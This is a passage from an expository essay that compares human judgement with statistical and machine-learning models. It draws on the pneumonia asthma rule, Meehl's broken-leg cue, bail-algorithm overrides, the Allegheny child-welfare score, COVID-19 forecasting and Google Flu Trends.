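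This correlation doesn't show that the number of pictures was the cause. Larger collections usually contain more varied pictures too, and variety was the main explanation for CLIP's robustness. Training on the right task can also help. Networks that Lonnqvist and colleagues trained specifically on broken outlines favoured shape even more than networks that other researchers had trained to favour it.

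*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that ordinary convolutional networks rely on texture because of their design, and that they need new ways to combine information from distant parts of a picture, not just more data. Lonnqvist and colleagues' results suggest that design isn't the main cause of the differences between existing networks, but they can't rule out that a new design would do better with the same data.

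Some evidence suggests that a network's design affects how closely its vision resembles ours. Santa Fe Institute's *Do deep learning models recognize 3D shapes in the same way* (2026) compares people with two leading types of network on objects reduced to sparse clouds of points, which people can still recognise. Networks came closer to people when they combined small groups of points into larger parts in stages.

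For three-dimensional vision, training on several views of an object may matter more than a network's size or design. Researchers can test this ability by showing a picture of an object and asking which of two other pictures shows the same object from another angle. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that networks trained on ImageNet performed much like people when the two candidates were different kinds of object, such as a chair and a car, but far worse than people when both were chairs. Telling a chair from a car requires only the kind of category knowledge that networks learn from ImageNet.

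In May 2026, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa reported the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception (*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*). These networks learned from sequences of pictures showing several views, together with information about the observer's movement. This is closer to what a person experiences when walking around a chair than unrelated photographs are.

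Part of the gap between people and earlier networks therefore came from the networks' training data rather than a fixed limit of machine vision. When a test compares people with a network trained on still photographs, the results also reflect the difference between those photographs and what people see in everyday life. Researchers can retrain the network on other data and test it again, but they can't change what a person saw in childhood.

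## What can human judgement use that a fitted model cannot?

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist with an equation for predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening. The equation uses facts such as the professor's age and academic subject, and it gives a probability of 90% for tonight. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible sociologist would abandon the 90% estimate, although none of the equation's inputs has changed.

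Psychologists call a rare, decisive fact that a statistical rule leaves out a broken-leg cue. Adding an input for it would achieve little. If a professor has a broken leg on one evening in 5,000, a record of 1,000 evenings has about an 82% chance of containing no such evening, and training could not give the input a meaningful weight. The rule would also need inputs for burst pipes, funerals, fires at the cinema and many other rare events. University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) gives a similar example from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. A jockey's past results are a good guide to the next race, and goldenrod growing by the track is normally irrelevant, but it can affect the result if the jockey is allergic to it.

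The sociologist doesn't need records of professors with broken legs, because anyone who has seen a person on crutches can guess how a broken leg would affect an evening out. But people can also see decisive exceptions where there are none, so the existence of broken-leg cues doesn't show that people predict better than models overall.

### How doctors explained the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and safer for low-risk patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which produced readable if-then rules, had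 learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

The researchers asked doctors about this rule at their next meeting, according to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Together, the doctors and researchers reasoned as follows:

1. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the rule conflicted with what they knew.
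2. They did not dismiss it as a mistake. They thought it was probably a true pattern in the data and asked what could have produced it.
3. People with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals probably admitted most of them immediately, some directly to intensive care.
4. This treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients.
5. The project wanted to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. A low predicted risk could send patients with asthma home, without the treatment that had made their risk low.

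Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital sees 1,000 patients with asthma. It treats 950 intensively, of whom 38 die, and sends 50 home, of whom 15 die. The overall death rate is 5.3%, about half the 11% among all patients in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed. A model that predicts 5.3% is correct as long as treatment stays the same, and a held-out test would confirm it. But if the hospital sent all 1,000 home and 30% died, there would be 300 deaths instead of 53.

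The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they had no way to find other such patterns. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually intensive treatment, and the network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that people could see and change.

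Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible model that people can still read to data on 14,199 of the project's patients. The model, which adds up a separate curve for each of 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs of inputs, had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that the last two patterns have the same cause as the asthma pattern, but nobody in the original project had noticed them, so doctors could not use their knowledge to correct them until someone pointed them out.

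Leaving asthma out of the data would not reliably solve the problem, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from other inputs, such as wheezing, where it would be harder to spot. Caruana recommends keeping inputs like asthma during training and then editing what the model has learned about them.

The doctors' explanation was a hypothesis, and evidence from other illnesses suggests that prompt admission may not be the only reason patients with asthma died less often. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied patients who were all already critically ill with sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pooled Spanish studies of COVID-19 and found that, among patients in hospital, the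 odds of death were 27% lower for those with asthma. These figures don't refute the doctors, because hospitals may admit people with asthma at an earlier stage of an illness, or the groups may differ in age. The objection to using the model required only that treatment could have lowered the death rate and that the hospital intended to change the treatment, so it holds even if the doctors' explanation is incomplete.

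### Four possible advantages

People drew on several different things in these examples, and more inputs would supply only some of them.

| What people can use | Example from the pneumonia project | Would more inputs supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that nobody recorded as inputs | Which patients went to intensive care | Yes, if the facts are common enough |
| Knowledge from other domains | What asthma does to the lungs | No, though training data from those domains might |
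| Causal and counterfactual reasoning | What would happen to the same patients at home | Only with assumptions about causes, or an experiment |
| Noticing a changed question and seeking new evidence | The predictions would now decide who receives treatment | No |

Unrecorded facts are the easiest kind of missing information to supply to a model. A doctor may see that a patient is confused, or hear from a relative that the patient has stopped eating. A hospital could record both facts, and with enough cases a model could learn how much they matter. The model would still lack the rare facts that nobody thought to list.

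People can use knowledge from other domains to work out what records mean. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, and none had a rate between 40 and 120. Anyone who knows that a living patient's heart beats can tell that 0 must be a code, but a model can't get that knowledge from the other columns in the table. Caruana and colleagues worked out that staff had entered 0 for every rate they considered normal.

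*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field as of 2014, gives the example of a robot waiter that finds a dead cockroach in a wine glass. People know not to pour the wine even if they have never seen this happen. According to the review, many domains have a few very common cases and a "long tail" of rare ones, so a system that has learned only the common cases will keep encountering unfamiliar ones.

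A record of each patient's treatment is of limited use for causal reasoning. In the invented figures, 30% of the patients with asthma who went home died. But doctors would normally have sent home only the mildest cases, so the other 950 would probably have had a higher risk of dying if they had been sent home too. Correcting for this requires knowing how the doctors chose, or assigning patients to treatment at random, which is usually unethical. Once someone has supplied the causal assumptions, a computer can work out their consequences, as Pearl and Bareinboim's procedure does. In such cases, people contribute by knowing which assumptions are reasonable.

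The question a prediction has to answer may change while the data stay the same, so someone has to know what the prediction is for. Caruana points out that an insurer could correctly use the low predicted risk for patients with asthma, because it wants to know how many patients will die under the usual treatment. A hospital deciding whom to admit would have the same inputs and outcomes but would need a different answer.

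People can also look for evidence that isn't in the data. The newer pneumonia model showed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues considered whether changes in activity or health insurance at retirement might explain the jump at 67, and whether doctors might treat people over 85 differently. They also considered that the jump at 86 might be an accident of the fitting, and suggested training on another sample to see whether it persisted. Engineers can build a system that requests more information, as Waymo's cars did at dark traffic lights, but the pneumonia models only calculated a risk from 46 inputs.

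### Dreyfus and the problem of relevance

To use this knowledge, people have to recognise which part of it matters. The sociologist knows thousands of facts about the professor, but immediately sees that the broken leg is important and the colour of the plaster cast is not. Explaining how people do this is part of what philosophers call the frame problem. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) defines the problem as explaining how a system without magical powers can respond to what is relevant in each context.

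The name comes from a narrower problem in AI, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains with an example. A program that reasons by formal logic has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. The program cannot conclude that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. Listing everything that each action leaves unchanged would take almost 100,000 statements for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Researchers have largely solved this problem by formalising the assumption that things stay the same unless there is evidence of change.

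The philosophers' problem, how to tell what is relevant, is harder. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, any spoon in the cup moves too, and the shelf under the cup is exposed. The exposed shelf matters if the robot is cleaning the cupboard but not if it is making tea. A programmer could write rules for what is relevant in each context, but the robot would first have to recognise the context. To do that, it would need to know which features of the situation were relevant, and this depends on a wider context. Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that anything might turn out to be relevant, so nobody can decide in advance what to leave out. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but this doesn't explain how anyone could realise that bananas and mandolins matter to the problem at hand.

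One reply is that people don't fully solve this problem either. Beginners at chess often miss the consequences of a move even though they can see the whole board. Fodor accepted that people have limits, but objected that these limits don't explain how people decide what to consider and what to ignore.

These arguments were mainly about programs that store facts as sentences. A fitted model such as the pneumonia score avoids the regress because its designers choose the inputs and the outcome, and training determines how much each input counts. This approach fails when the outcome depends on something outside those inputs.

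*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) extended the argument to neural networks. A network has to give the same answer to new cases of the same type, but its training examples don't determine what counts as the same type. Intelligence-test questions that ask for the next number in a sequence have the same problem. Several continuations are always possible, and people agree on one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that gives an unexpected answer may have learned a different definition of the type.

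One network learned to tell stars from moons by their position. Designers can prevent this by allowing only the kinds of rule they consider reasonable. Dreyfus and Dreyfus object that the network then has only the intelligence its designers built in for that context, and lacks the common sense to adapt to another. They suggest that a network might need a humanlike body, with human needs and emotions, to generalise as people do.

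Later experiments support Dreyfus and Dreyfus's diagnosis better than their suggestion that networks would need to have needs and emotions. D'Amour and colleagues found many models that fitted the same data but behaved differently in other conditions. But networks trained on several views of each object have matched human accuracy in tests of three-dimensional perception without having needs or emotions. However, those tests cover only a small part of what Dreyfus and Dreyfus meant by common sense.

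### Context of use and "counter-to-data" reasoning

In *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2022), Denning and Arquilla apply a similar argument to modern AI. They argue that machines fail in new settings because they "cannot read the context of use". People share what philosophers call a background of obviousness, which includes everything they know without having to state it. Denning and Arquilla compare it to knowledge that a community hands down through its practices and stories. Because it is unwritten, nobody can turn it into rules for a machine. They use "frame problem" more loosely than philosophers do, to mean that AI systems tend to make mistakes in contexts they weren't built for.

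Denning and Arquilla conclude that a neural network cannot detect that someone is using it improperly. The pneumonia score fits this description, since it would have given an insurer the same output as a hospital deciding whom to admit. The conclusion is too strong as a general claim about unfamiliar conditions, because some methods do detect unfamiliar inputs, though unreliably. Denning and Arquilla recommend leaving judgements about context to people and fast calculation to machines, partly because a machine's search can reveal options that human bias hides. Their example is a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that human players had considered absurd.

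In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Teppo Felin and Mari Sako accept that algorithms predict better than people when a problem is well defined, recurs often and comes with plenty of data. They argue that people have the advantage when the data are missing, disputed or wrong, because people can question evidence that looks conclusive or run experiments to produce evidence that doesn't exist yet. They call this "counter-to-data" reasoning.

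Their main example is Airbnb. In the 2000s, investors and hotel experts dismissed the idea that travellers would pay to stay in strangers' homes, and no data suggested that they would. The founders reasoned that the obstacles were a lack of trust and the difficulty of matching guests with hosts. They thought the business might work if a website could solve both problems, for instance with a ratings system, and they tested this by building one.

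Airbnb is weak evidence that human judgement has a general advantage over models, because Felin and Sako chose the example after the company had succeeded. Many other founders have ignored unfavourable evidence and failed. The example shows that reasoning against the available data can work, but not that people can tell when to do it.

They also cite research which found that investors in new companies who relied on data analysis tended to choose companies similar to earlier ones, and that those companies were less likely to become major successes. In another study, the best predictor of a new company's success was disagreement among expert judges. This suggests that unusual ideas are valuable, but if the judges disagreed, many of them must have been wrong. A statistical model could also use the amount of disagreement as an input.

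The asthma case is better evidence for Felin and Sako's view. The doctors accepted the pattern but rejected the conclusion that patients with asthma needed less care, and they had a causal reason to reject it before anyone was harmed. Felin and Sako also mention puzzles that language models up to 2024 failed to solve, but those failures are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

### A difference of kind or of breadth?

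Two explanations fit the asthma case. The doctors may have done something that no system for finding patterns in data can do, or they may have learned from much more varied data than the model had.

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg argue that human judgement differs in kind from AI, because AI predicts from past data, whereas people form theories about causes and test them by acting on the world. Walter Quattrociocchi made a related argument in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, May 2026), comparing a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never examined a body. In an experiment with 50 people and six language models, people justified their ratings of news sources by referring to facts and past events, while the models' justifications reflected patterns in language. These justifications are only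 indirect evidence, because people and models may not accurately describe how they reached an answer.

The opposing view is that human background knowledge also comes from data. Evolution shaped the brain through the successes and failures of earlier generations. Culture passes on what other people have learned, and each person adds their own experience. Denning and Arquilla's own comparison with inherited community knowledge fits this account. Felin and Holweg quote two supporters of similar ideas. The computing pioneer Alan Turing likened an infant's brain to a notebook full of blank sheets and thought people could teach machines much as they teach children. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found it hard to imagine that, with enough data, there would be anything left that only humans could do.

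The limits of the hospital's records support this second view. Neither a doctor nor a computer could have learned from those records alone what would happen without the usual treatment, so the doctors must have used other information, such as what they had learned about untreated asthma. A model trained on 46 facts about each of several thousand patients didn't have that information, so the comparison doesn't show how the doctors and the model would differ if both had it.

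Felin and Holweg reply that people learn from too little data for this explanation to work. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in the first five years. The largest language models of early 2024 trained on an estimated 13 trillion words or parts of words, about 350,000 times as many. But a child also sees, touches and moves things, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Felin and Holweg acknowledge both points in a footnote. A word count therefore doesn't show how much information a child has received.

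The best argument for the first view is that people can act on the world. A child who pushes a cup off a table learns what pushing does, and medical researchers learn from trials in which they choose the treatment. Someone who only watches cannot always tell a cause from a coincidence, however long they watch. Supporters of the breadth view can answer that a model can learn from experimental results too, since they are also data. The two sides still disagree over whether a system with broad enough training, including the results of many actions, would detect by itself when existing evidence is misleading and identify which new experiment to run.

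Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633. They predict that it would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because most of the texts put the Earth at the centre. They think it would be more likely to accept Tycho Brahe's popular claims about astrology, since it could not check either idea. However, most scholars of the time also believed that the Earth was at the centre, and Galileo had seen things through a telescope that none of the older texts described.

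A fair test would give people and a broadly trained system the same texts, the same opportunity to request measurements, and a question whose accepted answer was later found to be wrong. The system's training data would have to predate that correction. If the system doubted the accepted answer, chose a measurement that could settle the question and drew the right conclusion as often as people did, this would be strong evidence against a difference in kind. If people kept succeeding where systems failed, even as the systems' training came to cover everything relevant that the people knew, the breadth view would be hard to defend.

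The test would also need questions on which the accepted answer is right. Otherwise, a system that rejected every consensus would get a perfect score. Historical questions, such as whether the Earth goes round the Sun, would be unfair because anyone taking the test today would already know the answers. The researchers would have to use questions that are still open and wait for the answers.

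## Do people predict better than models when conditions change?

Psychologists have compared people's predictions with those of much simpler systems for almost a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces these comparisons back to a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Burgess, which the Illinois parole board published in 1928. Burgess predicted whether each prisoner would succeed on parole by counting how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

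In 1943, Sarbin compared how accurately college counsellors and an equation predicted new students' college grades. The equation used only school grades and an aptitude test score. The counsellors also had other test results, an eight-page form about each student's background and an interview. They were about as accurate as the equation for women, and less accurate for men.

Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about 20 such studies, and the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one. A later meta-analysis, which Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000, covered 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. Formulas did better in 64, people did better in 8, and the other 64 showed little difference. A method counted as better only if its lead was at least roughly equivalent to 60% correct against 50%. People had more information than the formula in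 most of the studies and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula.

One reason for these results is that people are inconsistent. A formula gives a fact the same weight every time, but a person may treat it as important in one case and overlook it in the next.

If researchers build and test a formula in the same clinic, they have only shown that it works on held-out cases from that clinic. Clinicians often object that a formula from elsewhere may not suit their patients. Grove and Meehl reply that if a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians in several studies and loses 10% in a new clinic, it is still ahead. Clinicians also learned from particular patients and teachers, so their judgement may not suit the new clinic any better. Formulas also often predict remarkably well even with equal or randomly scrambled weights,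 so they don't need exact weights for each clinic.

This reply works only if the formula's accuracy falls by less than its lead over human judgement. The schizophrenia models that Chekroud and colleagues tested did no better than chance in other trials, and a model that relies on a shortcut can do worse than chance when the shortcut's link to the outcome reverses. Grove and Meehl offer sounder practical advice, which is that a clinic that doubts a formula can have someone count its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. This costs very little.

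### Seeing too many broken legs

Meehl's sociologist was right to abandon the equation after hearing about the professor's broken leg. Clinicians who reject a formula's prediction often say they have noticed a similar exception. Grove and Meehl accept that such exceptions exist but use simple arithmetic to show that clinicians must often be wrong when they claim to have found one.

Suppose a prediction is either yes or no, and a clinician departs from the formula in a share d of cases. In each of these cases, exactly one of them is right. If the clinician is right in a share b of them, then

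clinician's accuracy − formula's accuracy = d(2b − 1).

Overriding a formula improves accuracy only if the person is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree with it. Clinicians were rarely more accurate than the formula overall, so when they disagreed with it, they must usually have been wrong at least as often as they were right. They may not notice this, because they remember the mistakes they prevented better than the ones they caused.

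The broken leg is also an unusually clear exception, because anyone can see the cast and understand how it limits a person's movements. By contrast, a parole board that hears about a prisoner's new girlfriend can't be sure that she is a good influence, or that a good influence will prevent another crime.

Many disagreements may come from weighing ordinary facts inconsistently rather than from a supposed broken leg. In an invented example, a clinician disagrees with the formula about 100 patients. Ten of them have a real broken-leg cue, and the clinician is right about nine of those. The other 90 disagreements come from inconsistency, and the clinician is right about 36. Overall, the clinician is right 45 times and the formula 55 times, so the formula leads by 10. If the clinician ignored broken-leg cues but stayed inconsistent, the formula would lead by 18. If the clinician departed from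 the formula only for broken legs, the clinician would lead by 8.

Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that clinicians follow the formula by default and set a high threshold for overruling it. In 1996, they knew of no study that had tested whether this works.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied how judges override an algorithm's bail recommendations in a large city in the eastern United States. The algorithm recommends whether to release or detain each defendant before trial, based on facts such as age and previous arrests, and a judge makes the final decision. By law, the judges should release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, where misconduct means a missed court date or a new arrest. Across 37,855 cases, the 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the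 recommendations to detain.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge is good at telling who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 83 of every 100 defendants, the comparison is with the 83 that the algorithm rates as safest.

The judge will have detained some of those 83, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The court assigns cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so different judges see similar defendants, but they release different shares of them. The researchers used these differences to estimate the missing outcomes. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how much misconduct there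 would be if everyone below that score were released.

On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. For a judge who releases 830 defendants in 1,000, this means about 20 more cases of misconduct. Overall, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode similar recommendations about as often, so the difference probably came from how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after a hearing for someone else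 who had been arrested for serious violence while on release, a vivid case but one with almost no bearing on the next defendant.

The city could not give more freedom to only the best judges, because estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably. Training might help. Angelova and colleagues cite research on a large forecasting tournament, where attempts to improve people's forecasts worked mainly by making the forecasts less noisy.

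The setting was also favourable to the algorithm. The city had tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to look for new evidence. The data end in March 2020, when the pandemic led the city to stop using the algorithm. They show how the judges compared with an up-to-date model under fairly stable conditions, but not how the two would have compared once the pandemic suddenly changed how the courts worked.

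### Testing whether experts know something extra

A person can be less accurate than a model and still have useful information that it lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard risk score uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and two blood tests. The test works as follows:

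1. Pair up patients who are identical, or nearly identical, on the nine facts.
2. In a random selection of the pairs, swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times.
4. If the real decisions almost always contain fewer errors than the swapped ones, the doctors must have used something beyond the nine facts.

A swap changes the number of errors only if the doctors admitted one patient and not the other, and only one of the two needed to be in hospital. This was true of 44 of the 1,000 most similar pairs, all of which were identical on the nine facts. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed to be there. If they had no information beyond the nine facts, this would be as unlikely as getting 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

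Alur and colleagues suggest that one such piece of information could be whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score. Even so, simple rules based on the score compared well with the doctors:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients chosen by doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
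| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule makes the most correct decisions, but no hospital would want it because it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care. The rule with a threshold of 1 is a more realistic alternative to the doctors' judgement. It misses slightly more of the serious cases than the doctors do but admits fewer people unnecessarily.

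The test is good evidence that the doctors knew something extra, but it doesn't show how useful that knowledge is. The knowledge affected the result in only 44 of 1,000 pairs, partly because the doctors admitted almost everyone. The title of *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) makes the same distinction. The test also doesn't account for the possibility that admitting a patient changes the outcome, as it did for people with asthma in the pneumonia project.

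### When the score itself is wrong

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study people working with a model whose inputs were wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they could see a risk score from 1 to 20 that an algorithm calculated from government records. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the system marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

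For some time, the system wrongly entered zeros for some facts in those records. Many scores were still about right, but others were much too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done in 11,802 cases from before and after the tool was introduced.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases with the highest recalculated risk before it was introduced and 71% afterwards. But their decisions matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the rest. The hotline workers seem to have picked out families who needed help. Social workers who visited the families offered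 services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, and in only 15% of the others.

They were not as good at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the system marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of those families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, and declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval.

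The workers had heard the calls and could look up the correct records, so they could still learn the facts that the fault had erased. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer workers, who have always had a score, might not do as well. In the hospital example, a doctor needs information beyond the risk score, such as the patient's healthy appearance and the laboratory's original report, to recognise that a blood test result is in the wrong units.

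People may also go along with a tool after a much more obvious change. *Risk assessment as policy* studied a tool that advised US immigration officers whether to detain or release people. On 5 June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and their supervisors largely cancelled out this small change by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release. The officers may have seen the new recommendations as a change of policy, in which case they were following orders rather than misjudging risk. But the result shows that having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct the tool.

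### Forecasting COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed researchers to compare people and models while conditions were changing for both, because the disease was new and governments kept changing the rules that affected how it spread. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes forecasts that thirteen teams of modellers made over ten weeks in the autumn of 2020. Both countries tightened their restrictions during those weeks. Reported cases then fell in Poland, while in Germany they levelled off and began to rise again. The teams' forecasts differed considerably. The study focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead, because new restrictions have less effect over that time.

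In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected predictions of cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead from researchers and volunteers, who also indicated how uncertain they were. The team combined these predictions into a crowd forecast and compared it with a combination of models, using a score that penalises both missing the true figure and giving too wide a range. The crowd was overconfident, but its error score for cases two weeks ahead was 11% lower than that of the combined models. Its error score for deaths was 26% higher.

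One possible reason is that deaths follow cases after a fairly regular delay, which a model can calculate. The number of cases depends more on new restrictions and how people react to them. Someone who hears that schools will close can lower their forecast the same day, while the forecast from a model that only extends recent case numbers will not change until those numbers do.

*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a follow-up study, covered May to August 2021, when England lifted most of its restrictions. The crowd predicted cases and deaths about as well as a combination of European models, but the result depended on details of the scoring, such as whether errors were measured in absolute numbers or on a logarithmic scale. On a logarithmic scale, predicting 20,000 cases when there are 10,000 counts the same as predicting 200 when there are 100.

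The UK researchers also tried to combine the strengths of people and models. Some participants predicted only how many others each infected person would infect on average, and a simulation used their predictions to forecast cases and deaths. These forecasts were about as good as direct ones for cases but worse for deaths.

People did better against models here than in most of Grove and Meehl's studies, but several things differed besides the changing conditions. The human forecast combined many people's answers, which partly cancels out individual errors, whereas a doctor or judge usually decides alone. The models had less than two years of data on the disease, even in the later study. The modellers could also adjust their models as the pandemic developed, so the models' forecasts contained human judgement too. The results suggest that a group of people can match good models in an unfamiliar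 situation, but not that people cope much better with change.

### Google Flu Trends and the latest observation

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors was for flu. It underestimated the spread of swine flu in the summer of 2009, according to *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an essay by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in Behavioral Scientist. Google revised the model several times, then shut it down in 2015.

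Flu normally peaks in winter, so a model fitted to ordinary years can rely on web searches that are common in winter for other reasons. Those searches no longer indicate how much flu there is when it spreads in summer. People may also search for flu because it is in the news, which changes how searches relate to illness.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates with a simple rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will be the same as the most recent one on record. The rule was more accurate over data from 2007 to 2015.

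Gigerenzer, who worked on the study, argues that large amounts of past data help in a stable world but can mislead in an unstable one. The rule comes from psychology. In the early nineteenth century, the philosopher Thomas Brown observed that people recall recent experiences more quickly than distant ones. Newer research suggests that people rely on the latest experience when conditions are unstable and the distant past is a poor guide, rather than automatically.

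An invented example shows when this works. Suppose flu accounts for 2% of visits on average, and the figure varies at random from week to week with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 percentage points. Then the average rises by J and stays there. The expected squared errors of two simple rules are:

| Rule | Before the change | In the weeks after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the old average | σ² | σ² + J² |
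| Repeat the latest figure | 2σ² | 2σ² |

In stable conditions, repeating the latest figure has twice the expected squared error of using the old average, because both the latest figure and the next one contain random variation. After the change, repeating the latest figure does better if the jump in the average (J) is larger than the standard deviation of the random variation (σ). If the average rises by 0.5 points, the typical error (the square root of the figure in the table) is 0.28 points for the latest figure and 0.54 for the old average. Neither rule predicts the jump in the week it happens. Real flu figures also rise and fall gradually, which improves the accuracy of the latest-figure rule even in ordinary years.

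Castle objects in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* that Katsikopoulos and colleagues confuse simplicity with adaptability. The example supports this objection because its two rules are equally simple, but only one adapts. A complex model that gave enough weight to the latest figures could adapt too.

The latest figure is also a poor guide when an epidemic is growing steadily. *Reply to commentaries on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”* proposes a second rule for such cases, which assumes that the latest trend will continue. If cases rise from 100 to 150 in a week, this rule predicts 200 for the following week, whereas relying on the latest figure predicts 150. The second rule will be closer while the epidemic grows at that rate but will overshoot when it peaks. Choosing between the rules therefore requires some idea of whether the epidemic is still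 growing or nearing its peak.

The failure of Google Flu Trends is weak evidence for human judgement because the method that beat it was another formula, which a computer can apply without understanding anything about flu. People contributed the decision to ignore nearly all the past data.

### How far human experience transfers

People can use knowledge from one domain in another, but they often don't notice that it applies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak demonstrated this in *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980). They asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so they are strong only where they meet.

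Before seeing the tumour problem, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large army, so the general divides it into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. In these and later experiments, about one student in ten solved the problem without the story and about three in ten after reading it. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters solved it, which suggests that most students could apply the idea but few thought of doing so unprompted.

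The doctors who questioned the asthma rule had similar help, because researchers showed them the rule and asked about it. They missed comparable patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease when no one prompted them.

Experts also make many judgements without conscious reasoning. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors in such judgements, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied the successes of experienced firefighters and other professionals. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted only when the situation contains cues that are reliably related to what happens next, and the expert has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

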